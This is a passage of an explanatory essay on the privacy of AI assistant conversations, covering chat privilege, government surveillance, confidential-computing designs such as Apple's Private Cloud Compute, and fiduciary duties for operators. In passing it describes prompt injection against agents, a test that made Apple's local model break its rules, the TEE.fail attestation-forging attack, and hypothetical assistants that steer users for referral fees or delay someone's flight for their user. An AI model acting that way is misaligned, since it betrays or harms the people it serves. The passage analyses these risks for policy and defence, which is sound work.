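Altman has urged some form of privilege for AI chats. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that conversations with therapists and lawyers have it, but "we haven't figured that out yet for when you talk to ChatGPT" (SOFX, *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns*, 2025). The argument is that people now take troubles to chatbots that they would otherwise take to a professional, often because they can't afford one or are ashamed to see one. If they fear a court will read the conversation, they may not ask for help at all.

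The law professor Ira Robbins replies in *Against an AI Privilege* that privilege protects relationships, so doing the same job as a privileged person isn't enough to qualify. He notes that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, even though they can do an accountant's sums. Lawyers and therapists owe enforceable duties and can lose their licences. A diary isn't privileged either, though it may contain the same confession as a chat.

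Privilege also keeps evidence from courts, so judges want proof that the secrecy is necessary. When the Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapist's privilege, nearly every state already had one, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Robbins sees no comparable evidence for AI, because people already confide in services that have no privilege. The surveys described earlier support him. But users' past openness is weak evidence of how they will behave in future, because many are unsure who can read their chats and may become more guarded as more chats are used as evidence in trials.

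He also has practical objections. People could run damaging documents through a chatbot and then claim they were privileged. Courts would have to separate legal and therapeutic exchanges from requests for recipes, often within the same conversation. And the privilege might mostly protect the companies, by hiding how their products behave.

The Tumbler Ridge case lends some support to this last worry, because OpenAI was trying to keep the logs sealed in a lawsuit about its own conduct. A law could avoid the problem by giving the privilege to the user alone, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, but it would then need a rule for users who have died.

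Robbins wants legislatures to write confidentiality rules for sensitive uses such as crisis support, rather than create a privilege. The rules would limit what operators keep and how they use it, and would let a judge supervise disclosure when someone's safety is at stake. They would probably help most users more than privilege would, because privilege has no effect on a thief or an advertising system. But they would protect the woman who has started drinking again less than privilege would if her husband sought custody of their children, because a judge could still decide that the court needed to see her chats.

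### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

A government may also want an assistant's help with mass surveillance, which targets no particular suspect or account. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over the terms on which the military could use Claude. One of Anthropic's conditions was that the government wouldn't use Claude for domestic surveillance of American citizens. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

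In this part of the dispute, the government wanted to use Claude to search people's records, such as card payments. It was not reported to be asking for Claude users' conversations. But a model that can sort through card payments can also sort through chats, and by the earlier estimate, reading a million people's histories costs very little.

Shortly before the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that AI would make it worthwhile to collect much more data, since software could now interpret it all. Yank-Jacobs adds that governments can benefit without collecting anything new, because they already hold more data than their staff can read.

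Anthropic's refusal is a real but limited check because it binds only Anthropic. A government that can't use Claude may turn to a competitor or an openly available model. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, which suggests that some customers reward such refusals. However, the app is free to download, and the dispute also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity.

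### An order to scan every chat

Governments have a serious argument for scanning users' conversations. Software could check them all for signs of a planned massacre and show officials only the few that matched, so no person would read the rest. If Canadian police had received such an alert in June 2025, they might have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings. Much of the technology already exists, because operators run automated checks for abuse.

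An order to make an assistant scan for items on a list is dangerous because, once the scanner was running, officials could add protest plans or abortions to the list without changing anything else, and users wouldn't see the difference. A mistake in the list would affect every user on the same day.

In the United States, an order to scan all domestic chats for evidence of crime would probably be unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to specify what police may search, and courts can treat a search that the government forces a company to do as the government's own. This helps explain why Congress made companies report child abuse material without making them search for it.

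Foreign intelligence is the main exception. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress renewed it in 2024, the government could make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly searched all its customers' incoming emails on behalf of American intelligence agencies in 2015. Yahoo called the report misleading. OpenAI reported at most 249 affected accounts, which is evidence that it wasn't handing over chats on a large scale under these laws in late 2025. But foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment, so a ChatGPT user in London has less protection from American surveillance than one in Chicago.

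British law gives the government broader powers and puts more of the checks in statute. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue warrants for bulk interception if a judicial commissioner approves. These warrants must mainly target communications to or from people overseas, and officials need a further warrant to single out someone in Britain and examine the content of their communications. Ministers can also secretly order a company to maintain the technical ability to comply. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require some services to use approved software to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Parliament wrote that power for search engines and for services on which users share material with one another, so it fits a private chat with a model poorly. A general order to scan every British user's chats for any crime would go beyond both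 laws.

China's government faces far fewer obstacles. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to support the police and security services. Rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 also require providers to act against users who break the law with their services, keep records and report those users to the authorities. The constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but makes exceptions for state security and criminal investigation, and no independent judge has to approve police surveillance. A Chinese operator ordered to scan every chat would have little chance of overturning the order in court. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so these laws also affect people who use its app from abroad.

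## Designs that keep the operator from reading the data

An operator that can't read its users' chats can't sell them, lose them to a thief or give them to a court. Encryption alone doesn't prevent the operator from reading them, because an ordinary model has to work on readable text. Methods for computing on encrypted text exist, but they are 100 to 10,000 times slower, which is far too slow for a conversation with a large model. Every practical design therefore leaves the text readable somewhere and tries to control who can read it there.

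### A model on the user's own device

The simplest place to run the model is the user's phone. The phone downloads the model in a software update and generates the replies on its own processor. If the woman who has started drinking again asks such a model how to tell her husband, her question never leaves the phone. The company that made the model has no copy, so no one can get it from the company, whether they work there, break into its servers or send it a court order. Her husband can still read the conversation if he can unlock the phone, and his lawyer can ask a court to make her produce it.

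Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, released to the public in autumn 2026, partly works this way. Software on the phone answers some requests with local models and sends harder ones to servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

A local model is less capable than a server model. Apple's strongest local model needs an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or a recent iPad or Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory (Apple, 2026). The local model that Apple gives app developers can take in about 4,000 tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for the server version, according to Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*. Four thousand tokens is roughly 3,000 English words, enough for a few long emails but not an inbox. But the local model works offline and has no daily limit.

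Users can't always tell which requests stay on the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices before Siri AI came out. Proofreading ran locally, but requests to summarise a text went to a server. They found no setting that restricted Apple's AI to local models. Users can turn on a log and check afterwards what left the device, but few are likely to do this.

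In 2025 the security company Lumia found that the older Siri sent the contents of dictated messages, including WhatsApp messages, to Apple's servers when the task didn't require it (CyberScoop, 2025).

People who would rather not depend on Apple can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen estimates that such models have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. But the largest don't fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop (Lambert would have needed a $5,000 server), so the models most people can run at home are further behind.

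Using a model that is a year behind may matter little for drafting an email or finding a lease, but it could matter more for security, because an attacker can use the newest model to write a prompt injection for the older one.

### Servers that the operator can't look into

Confidential computing is meant to make a powerful server as private as a phone by running the model in protected hardware designed so that the operator can't read the user's data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. In 2025 Meta followed with Private Processing, built for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google with Private AI Compute, which began with features on its Pixel phones. bitboom (2025) describes these systems as addressing the same problem.

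Suppose the woman's question is too hard for her phone. With Apple's system, it goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains anonymous tokens that entitle it to use the service. Apple signs them without seeing their final form, rather like signing a sheet of carbon paper through a sealed envelope. It can later recognise its own signature but not tell whose phone the token came from.
2. The phone checks the server. The server's hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running, a proof called attestation. The phone accepts only software that Apple has approved and entered in a public log.
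3. The phone encrypts the question so that only a server that has passed this check can read it, and sends it through another company's relay. The relay sees her internet address but not her question, and the server sees her question but not her address.
4. The server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

The last step depends entirely on the software, because cryptography can't force a machine to delete data. This is why the public log matters. If Apple prepared a version that secretly kept users' questions, phones wouldn't use it unless it appeared in the log, where somebody might notice it. Apple publishes the compiled programs and some of the source code, lets researchers run the server software themselves, and pays rewards for reports of serious flaws, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

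The system is meant to stop curious employees by giving Apple's staff no privileged access, even during an outage. It also keeps no questions on the servers that a thief could copy or a court could demand. Apple may still record the approximate size of a request, which feature it came from and how long it took, without linking this to an account. Siri's app also syncs past conversations between a user's devices through iCloud, so deleting a question from the server doesn't delete the conversation.

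Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published procedure, but found flaws in how it handles tokens, none of which revealed what anyone had asked. The researchers could use a "one-time" token up to five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's source code. Each token also contained a value that could let the server processing a request link requests from the same device.

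A more basic problem is that nobody outside Apple can compile the published source code and get exactly the programs that Apple runs. Researchers can study the compiled programs, but this is much harder than reading source code and makes a hidden fault easier to miss.

In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the auditors Ernst & Young examined Apple's assertion that it had effective controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute during the year to 30 April 2026. This kind of audit covers a company's procedures and can't rule out a flaw in the software. The audited period also ended before Apple announced its biggest change to the system.

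### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run its most demanding requests, including those in which the assistant uses tools, in Google's data centres. The hardware includes Intel processors, Nvidia chips and a Google security chip called Titan, but Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. Google shouldn't be able to read Apple users' data, and The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* reports that a contract also bars Google from training future models on it.

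Apple has less control over a building it doesn't own, so it added further protections. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed. For the parts that could leak data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built the underlying host software as open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

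Apple planned to phase in these protections during a summer preview, and promised research tools and further documentation later in the year. As of July, it hadn't disclosed which of Google's regions it was using (InfoQ, 2026).

Attestation is only as reliable as the chips that produce it. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX, the technology that protects the processors in Google's part of the system, and could then forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre has but an ordinary hacker lacks. The researchers didn't test Apple's service, and a forged attestation from Intel's hardware alone shouldn't satisfy a system that also requires one from another vendor's hardware.

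Apple also tries to prevent attackers from singling out a victim. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that anyone who wants a particular user's data must attempt a broad compromise of the entire system. In *PCC* (2024), an early outside review, Trail of Bits called this a new idea for machine learning and thought it would also limit the damage from leaky hardware. The requirement helps Bruce Wayne, whose enemies can't pay someone to watch only his requests. But if it works, most remaining attacks would target everybody, so the risk is lower, though more correlated across users.

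Assistants that use confidential computing have so far also been weaker. In tests between December 2025 and March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview outscored Apple's server model by 16.7 to 22.8 per cent on a general-knowledge test. The gap is probably due more to Apple's model than to confidential computing, and Apple describes its newest model as similar in quality to Google's best.

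These designs have another drawback that better models won't remove. If an operator keeps no chats and can't read them, its staff can't review them for signs of fraud or a planned killing. Apple can limit how many requests a device makes, but that wouldn't have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

### A data store kept apart from the model

Schneier and others have proposed separating users' records from the AI systems that use them. Each person would have one store containing their emails, purchases and the conclusions other systems had drawn about them. Any assistant could request information from it, and the user would decide what to release, see who had looked at the data and be able to withdraw access at any time.

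Suppose the woman asks an assistant to fill in a life insurance form. The assistant requests her date of birth, address and drinking habits from her store. The store releases the date and address under a rule she has already set, but prompts her before releasing her drinking habits. If that entry is two years out of date, she can correct it once, and every assistant that uses the store gets the new version.

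This stops an operator from automatically getting her whole file, and lets her change assistants without starting again. The operator can still read and keep whatever the store releases. After a year of requests, it could reconstruct much of the file, so the design works best with a model that runs on her own device or in confidential computing. Whoever hosts the stores also becomes a target. If one company hosted a billion of them and held the keys, most of the original problem would return.

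Schneier also wants the store to prove that its data are accurate and complete, for example to a bank considering a loan. This would help an honest borrower whom the bank might otherwise doubt. But once a complete, certified record exists, a bank can require borrowers to share it to get a loan.

The main drawback is that users must decide who may see what. Schneier wants fine-grained control and a system that people can use without training, but these are hard to combine. As with ChatGPT's health connections, many users would probably grant permanent access to avoid being asked each time.

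Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, started a project called Solid that gives people such stores, and Schneier has worked on extending it at the company Inrupt. In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagines an assistant, Charlie, that is loyal to its user, Bob, "legally, ethically and algorithmically". Because Bob trusts Charlie, he gives it all his data, which makes it more useful. But the store can supply only the data, and Charlie's loyalty depends on who trained it and wrote its instructions.

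### A model that belongs to one user

Branwen's *Guardian Angels* aims to provide loyalty as well, by giving each user a model trained to imitate them. An existing model would be trained further on the user's emails, chats and notes. When unsure what the user would want, the model would ask, then train on the answer. Unlike an ordinary assistant's model, it would change continually.

The model would not work toward an operator's sales targets, at least if its maker kept to the plan. Branwen also speculates that it would be much harder to trick. A general assistant has to accept instructions from anyone who might be its user, but a model trained to act as one particular person would treat an email demanding passwords much as that person would, and most people would ignore it.

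Branwen would rather people ran these models on tamper-proof cloud servers, whose software the owner can verify by attestation, than at home. A home server is exposed to burglars, nosy relatives and power cuts, and most people don't want to maintain one. Attackers have also planted malicious code in free software that hobbyists rely on. In the cloud, a guardian angel would depend on confidential computing to keep its host from reading the data.

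The model would also be a new kind of secret to steal. A thief who copied it would get much of what its owner had confided, and could test blackmail letters on its simulation of the owner. The owner couldn't easily remove an individual confession from the model. Branwen also wants a permanent log of everything the owner and the model do together, which a court could order the owner to hand over.

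The design is expensive. Branwen estimates that continuous training costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and suggests aiming for a service that costs over $1,000 a month. At $1,000 a month, serving a billion people would cost $12 trillion a year. Branwen cites an estimate that algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year. If the price fell at that rate, it would be about $37 a month after three years.

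Branwen has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to build such models, and so has a financial interest in the idea. The essay describes a first prototype, to be trained on Branwen's own writing, but gives no results, so it is unknown whether a personal model would resist prompt injection.

### Green's dinner for six

The day after Apple announced Siri AI, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that private servers solve only a small part of the problem. He accepts that they probably keep Apple and Google from reading what the model processes, but objects that a useful assistant also has to communicate with the outside world.

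He imagines asking an agent to arrange a business dinner for six people. The agent reads the user's messages to find out when everyone is free, and learns that one guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn and is having an affair. The agent then has to find a restaurant with a table for six, book it and send the invitations.

A careful agent would search for a restaurant with a suitable menu and a free table, but a careless one might send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model and ask it to find somewhere they would all like. The second method is easier to program and might find a better restaurant, but the affair could be among the thirty facts. The protected server would work perfectly in either case, so privacy also depends on the agent's judgement, and therefore on whoever trained it and wrote its instructions.

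Green describes three parties who could exploit this. A company that runs both the agent and the search engine has a commercial reason to make the agent's queries revealing. Strangers can use prompt injection, since the agent reads emails they send and can send messages itself. A government could require the agent to report crimes, or a company could choose to have it do so. Green writes that the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy "comes down mainly to a matter of prompting".

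The argument applies to all four designs. A model on the user's own phone can send too much to a search engine, and a data store can't control what an assistant does with a fact after receiving it. Keeping chats off the operator's servers is still worthwhile, because it removes the huge collection that a thief could copy at once. Green's agent leaks information a little at a time as it works, but if its instructions are careless, it does so for every user.

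### Whether Siri can reach the internet

A reader replied below Green's post that Siri may not work as he feared. The reader said that software on the phone manages each request, general knowledge comes from an index that Apple maintains, and the models can't access the public internet. The reader hadn't kept any sources, but Apple's statements support part of this. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters that the managing software is on the phone and that Siri doesn't use Google Search. It uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service for current events.

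The protection depends on where a request goes. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, when Siri needs to "go out to the web", it may send Apple the user's request "or a subset of it", and Apple may store what it receives.

| Destination | What it handles | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | Simpler requests and searches of the user's own files | Stays on the phone |
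| Private Cloud Compute, at Apple or Google | Harder requests | Deleted after the reply |
| Apple's search service | Current events and general knowledge | Apple may store it, but not linked to the user's account |
| ChatGPT, if the user turns on the extension | Requests the user sends there | OpenAI's own policy applies |

Apple has demonstrated something close to Green's dinner. *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a press event where an Apple executive, Mike Rockwell, asked Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch. Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. Rockwell then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri consulted the World Knowledge Service. The query presumably named the dishes from those private messages. Few people would mind Apple learning what they are bringing to lunch, but if a friend had written that she was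 bringing nothing alcoholic because she had just left rehab, the assistant would have had to decide whether to include that in its query.

Apple's documents don't make clear whether the models on its servers can contact the open internet. The contents list of its security guide, as ConductAtlas recorded it, has headings for a "Tool Gateway Protocol" and an agent that uses tools across several servers, but they don't show what the tools can reach.

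The reply therefore answers Green's worry about Google's search engine better than his more general worry about one company running both the agent and the search service, because Apple runs both for Siri. Apple may use people's queries to improve its search models and may send a random sample of them to other search tools. Users can turn off some of this storage, and Rockwell promised that Apple wouldn't show advertisements based on what Siri learns. Siri is considerably more private than an assistant that keeps every chat under the user's name, but what Apple does with the queries still depends on its policy.

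An assistant without internet access could still betray someone by sending a message. Siri can draft emails and act in other apps, so it might send the news about Mike to the wrong friend. Apple's engineers say in *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) that they limit what the model may do and treat outside text as data rather than instructions. Limits on the model's actions are the more dependable protection because they still apply after an attacker has fooled it.

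### One update for every phone

If the data moves from one company's servers to a billion phones, a thief who breaks into one phone gets only one person's secrets. In that respect, the phones are like separate butlers. But if they all run the same model and get their updates from the same company, they can still all fail at once.

As with a centralised assistant, a weakness in the shared model exposes every copy to attack. Heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reports that researchers at the RSAC security conference made Apple's local model break its rules in up to 76 per cent of 100 tests. They got it to produce forbidden material such as profanity, which isn't the same as stealing data. Apple has reportedly made changes in response.

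A faulty update could do more damage. Suppose a company sends a new model to a billion phones, and a mistake makes the model attach private notes to outgoing emails. If the company updates every phone on the same night, all billion users are at risk by morning. If it starts with 1 per cent and waits a week, 10 million are at risk, and their complaints may prompt the company to stop the update before it reaches the rest. A gradual release works for mistakes that people notice, but not for an update designed to copy data quietly and wait until every phone has it.

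Such an update could come from anyone who controlled the update channel, including a rogue employee, an intruder or a government that could compel the company. The theft would be harder to hide than copying a central database, because the data would have to leave a billion phones and somebody might notice the traffic. Users could protect themselves by refusing updates, but they would then miss fixes for security flaws that criminals already know about.

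Separate data stores and personal models have the same weakness if they share software. A million personal models trained from one base model could all inherit a flaw that someone hid in it, even though each learned from a different person.

Geer's advice to use different mechanisms that don't fail in the same way applies here too. Apple follows it for some of the hardware in Google's data centres, where two vendors must vouch for the software, but Apple alone approves that software. A phone could require a second, independent organisation to approve each update as well. If each organisation had a 1-in-1,000 chance of approving a malicious update in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of both doing so in the same year would be one in a million. The real figure would be higher, because both might miss the same well-hidden flaw or have to obey the same government.

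## Whether the law should bind assistants to loyalty and confidence

Even when protected hardware stops an operator from reading a chat, the operator can still instruct the assistant to recommend whoever pays. The law could forbid this, as it already forbids human agents from taking secret commissions.

*Does your electronic butler owe you a duty of confidentiality?* (Rumbold and Pierscionek, 2017) concludes that a robot that looks after a frail person at home may owe a duty of confidentiality in some cases. A machine with no moral sense can't have a moral duty, but "duty" can also mean a task that comes with a job. The paper argues that if a robot's job is to care for someone, it is reasonable to presume that keeping confidences is part of the job.

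Enforcement is harder, because nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. Rumbold and Pierscionek also doubted that consent would protect people with dementia, who may not understand what they are agreeing to. They preferred to build privacy into the machine's design, and thought that letting the person delete the robot's memory would sometimes help. A centralised assistant is run by a company with money to lose, so most later proposals place the duty on the company.

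### What a human agent owes

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists the main duties that American law places on human agents. As Bruce Wayne's employee, Alfred would owe him these duties.

| Duty | What the agent must do | What Alfred may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act solely for the principal | Work for the Joker on his days off |
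| No personal profit | Take no secret benefit from the position | Accept a kickback from the wine merchant |
| Confidentiality | Neither reveal nor reuse the principal's information | Sell a memoir |
| Disclosure | Report what the principal would want to know | Keep quiet about missing silver |
| Care | Be as competent and diligent as similar agents | Leave the front door unlocked |
| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and stay within them | Sell the car without permission |

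An agent who breaches a duty of loyalty or confidence must pay for the harm and may have to hand over any profit. An agent can be liable even when the principal has lost nothing. For example, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets has been disloyal even if the client is no worse off.

Someone who owes duties of loyalty and confidence is a fiduciary. Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must put another person's interests first because that person has trusted them with something valuable.

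### Companies as information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that because people trust some online companies with sensitive information, those companies should owe duties similar to those of doctors and accountants, who can't use what they learn against a client. Most online companies owe their users little more than they promise in their terms, which they can rewrite, but an information fiduciary would owe loyalty even if it hadn't promised it. Balkin wanted the duties to fit the service, so Facebook wouldn't owe everything a psychotherapist does.

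*A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkin, 2016) describes a voluntary version that Balkin later worked out with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. Companies that accepted the duties would get a single set of federal rules in place of many state and local ones. They would also agree to pass data only to others who accepted similar rules. But the companies with the most to gain from disloyalty can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

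The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that the fiduciary idea would make people complacent about the big platforms' power. In their own summary, *Symposium*, they explain that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. What is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, because advertisers pay the bills. According to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the idea in an interview, which suggests that he did not expect it to ruin his business.

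Tuch (2020) replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that a company's duties to its users do not legally conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break its duties to users can be personally liable, even if shareholders gain. Asset managers already owe loyalty to clients while their directors answer to shareholders.

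Tuch has the stronger argument on the narrow legal question. A director can't legally have the company dump toxic waste to raise the share price, and a statutory duty to users would likewise limit what directors could do for shareholders. But the company could still make money by acting against users, so it would have reason to read its duty as narrowly as possible and lobby for exceptions.

### Why assistants may fit the idea better

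*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that the proposal to impose fiduciary duties on platforms never took hold in law because platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary relationships need a defined purpose, real delegation and a person whose trust makes them vulnerable. Someone scrolling through Facebook hasn't asked it to do anything in particular. But companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, so people give them tasks and tell them secrets.

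Another of Khan and Pozen's objections is that Facebook doesn't need reams of personal data to connect people, whereas a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms. This objection is weaker for an assistant, which is more like the doctor because it can't fill in an insurance form without the user's personal details.

Under Marks's test, a court would consider how the operator markets and designs the assistant, how the assistant presents itself, and how people rely on it. Google calls Gemini a personal assistant but also asks users not to tell it secrets, so a court would find evidence on both sides. Marks thinks operators shouldn't be able to disclaim the duty in their standard terms, and that courts could start imposing it now.

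*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), argues that new legislation or regulation is necessary because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users don't control OpenAI or Google. Marks relies instead on the courts' general power to recognise new fiduciary relationships. Even if he is right, that route is slow, and a ruling about an app sold as a therapist may not settle much about a general assistant.

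In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog warn that full fiduciary duties could also make it quite costly for companies to use data at scale. They suggest that a less demanding duty might still be substantial. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply their proposed duty only to tasks that a user has delegated, starting with health care and finance.

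Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, began with design rather than law. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, discloses them and puts the user first. They want the operator's income to depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. If users pay for the assistant through a subscription or the price of a phone, the operator earns the same whichever hotel it books. They worry that only richer people might then get loyal assistants. The advertising income that users would have to replace is still small, since OpenAI's target for 2026 was about $2 per user, but the target may well grow.

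Loyalty needs limits too. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised to spend the same evening with his wife and with the secretary-general, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. A butler like Alfred Pennyworth would know that his employer didn't want that. They propose that advanced assistants learn how much their users care about other people and stay within hard ethical limits.

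An operator also has many principals, whose interests may conflict. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that designers must identify whose interests the system serves and combine them if there are several people. That is difficult if, for example, a married couple use the same service, the wife tells it she is drinking again, and her husband asks it whether she should drive the children to school. A human agent would need informed consent from both to serve them. Software can at least keep the two accounts separate, which a butler who had heard both conversations could not do. But if the husband's assistant can't use what she said, it may give him bad advice about his children's safety.

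Cheong and colleagues doubt that agency law can discipline AI agents, which have no money, reputation or liberty to lose. Suing the companies behind them is difficult when one firm trains the model, another runs it and a third writes the instructions, because the victim has to show whose decision caused the harm. This is a serious problem for someone suing over an app like Chat & Ask AI, which uses other companies' models, but less serious with ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers each train the model, write the instructions and store the records.

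### A paid recommendation, a sale and a government demand

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to find a clinic, and it recommends one that pays the operator a referral fee. A duty of loyalty would forbid a secret fee. A court might also hold the clinic liable. The law professor Daniel Solove, on his site TeachPrivacy, cites a 1965 case in which an insurer was liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence.

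If the operator discloses the fee, whether the recommendation is allowed depends on how strict the duty of loyalty is. Ordinary agency law lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require disclosure and also forbid steering that materially harms the user, so a disclosed fee from the best clinic might be acceptable. The ban on harmful steering matters because labels and a warning made little difference to what people chose in the e-book experiment described earlier. The duty of loyalty wouldn't cover an honest mistake, such as recommending a terrible clinic because the assistant's information is out of date. The user would have to rely on the duty of care instead.

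If an assistant's operator goes bankrupt, a data broker may offer to buy its records. In later work, summarised in *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin says the duties must "run with the data", so anyone who receives the data must owe the same loyalty, care and confidentiality. The broker could buy the records but couldn't use them against a user, which would make them worth much less to it. The duty wouldn't prevent the whole company from being sold to a careless owner or to someone the user distrusts. It also wouldn't help much if the buyer moved the records to a country whose courts ignored it.

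A government demand is harder to resist. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that people had no constitutional protection for the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the phone company. Balkin argues that this reasoning shouldn't apply to information given to a fiduciary, because people reasonably expect a fiduciary not to betray them, so the government should need a warrant to get it. That protection could matter a great deal if courts decide that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots. But judges would have to accept Balkin's argument, since companies' duties to users don't by themselves change the Constitution.

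A loyal operator would still have to obey a valid warrant, and a court could still order it to keep or produce chats for a lawsuit, as in the New York Times case. The duty also wouldn't settle when to report a dangerous user, so any workable version needs an exception for serious danger. Rumbold and Pierscionek mention a Japanese set of principles under which robots must not help criminals escape justice, and think these principles would require an electronic butler to betray some confidences.

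### Remedies when there are 100 million victims

If Alfred sold a secret to a newspaper, Wayne would probably find out and would know whom to sue. But if an operator quietly steered 100 million people to hotels that cost $5 more and kept the extra $500 million, few of them would notice, and none would hire a lawyer over $5. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits alone wouldn't hold operators to account, even if Congress gave users an explicit right to sue.

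A class action solves the problem of small claims by combining them into one worth $500 million. But American operators can avoid class actions by writing terms that require each user to go to private arbitration alone, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such terms since 2011. Victims must also show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists or criminals. The court allowed damages for the 1,853 people whose files the agency had sent to other businesses, but not for the other 6,332, whose files it had kept to itself. A user whose assistant has stored a damaging inference about her may therefore have no claim for damages in federal court until someone else receives it.

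Class actions also depend on somebody discovering the betrayal. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, repaying $500 million costs it only $50 million on average. To remove the profit, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, which here is $5 billion. A fine can be that large because it needn't match the victims' losses. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would have the FTC treat each affected user as a separate violation (Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*). At $50 for each of the 100 million users, the fine would be $5 billion.

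Better detection would allow smaller fines. If audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a $1 billion fine would be enough. Balkin wants regulators to be able to inspect companies' algorithms, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want operators to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies prove their innocence when they hold the evidence. Warner's bill would let users see a record of what their agent did, though a list of bookings wouldn't reveal the cheaper hotels the agent passed over.

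Money is a poor remedy for a leaked secret. An operator can refund a user $5, but it can't make the user's employer forget that the user drinks. A fine large enough to bankrupt the operator might also lead to the sale of its records.

Retention limits protect users before anything goes wrong. If an operator keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years, a thief who copies everything gets about a sixtieth as much from a user who has written steadily for five years. The limit has to cover the assistant's memory too, since a one-line summary of a secret can do as much damage as the conversation. That would make the assistant less useful to the many people who want it to remember them. A time limit also doesn't reduce the number of users exposed.

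An operator that takes reasonable care could still suffer a break-in that exposes all its users' secrets at once, and it may not have broken any duty. Khan and Pozen see the platforms' business model and market dominance as a main source of harm, and would change both directly. Balkin agrees that fiduciary duties can't replace competition law, but warns that competition policy alone might make some threats to privacy worse. Splitting up an operator would reduce the size of the largest possible leak, while a duty of loyalty would mainly make deliberate betrayal less likely.

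### What binds operators at the end of 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any operator that offers an assistant to people in the EU. The operator needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, and may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than its stated purposes require. Using data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation requires explicit consent or another listed exception. People can demand deletion in many circumstances and claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

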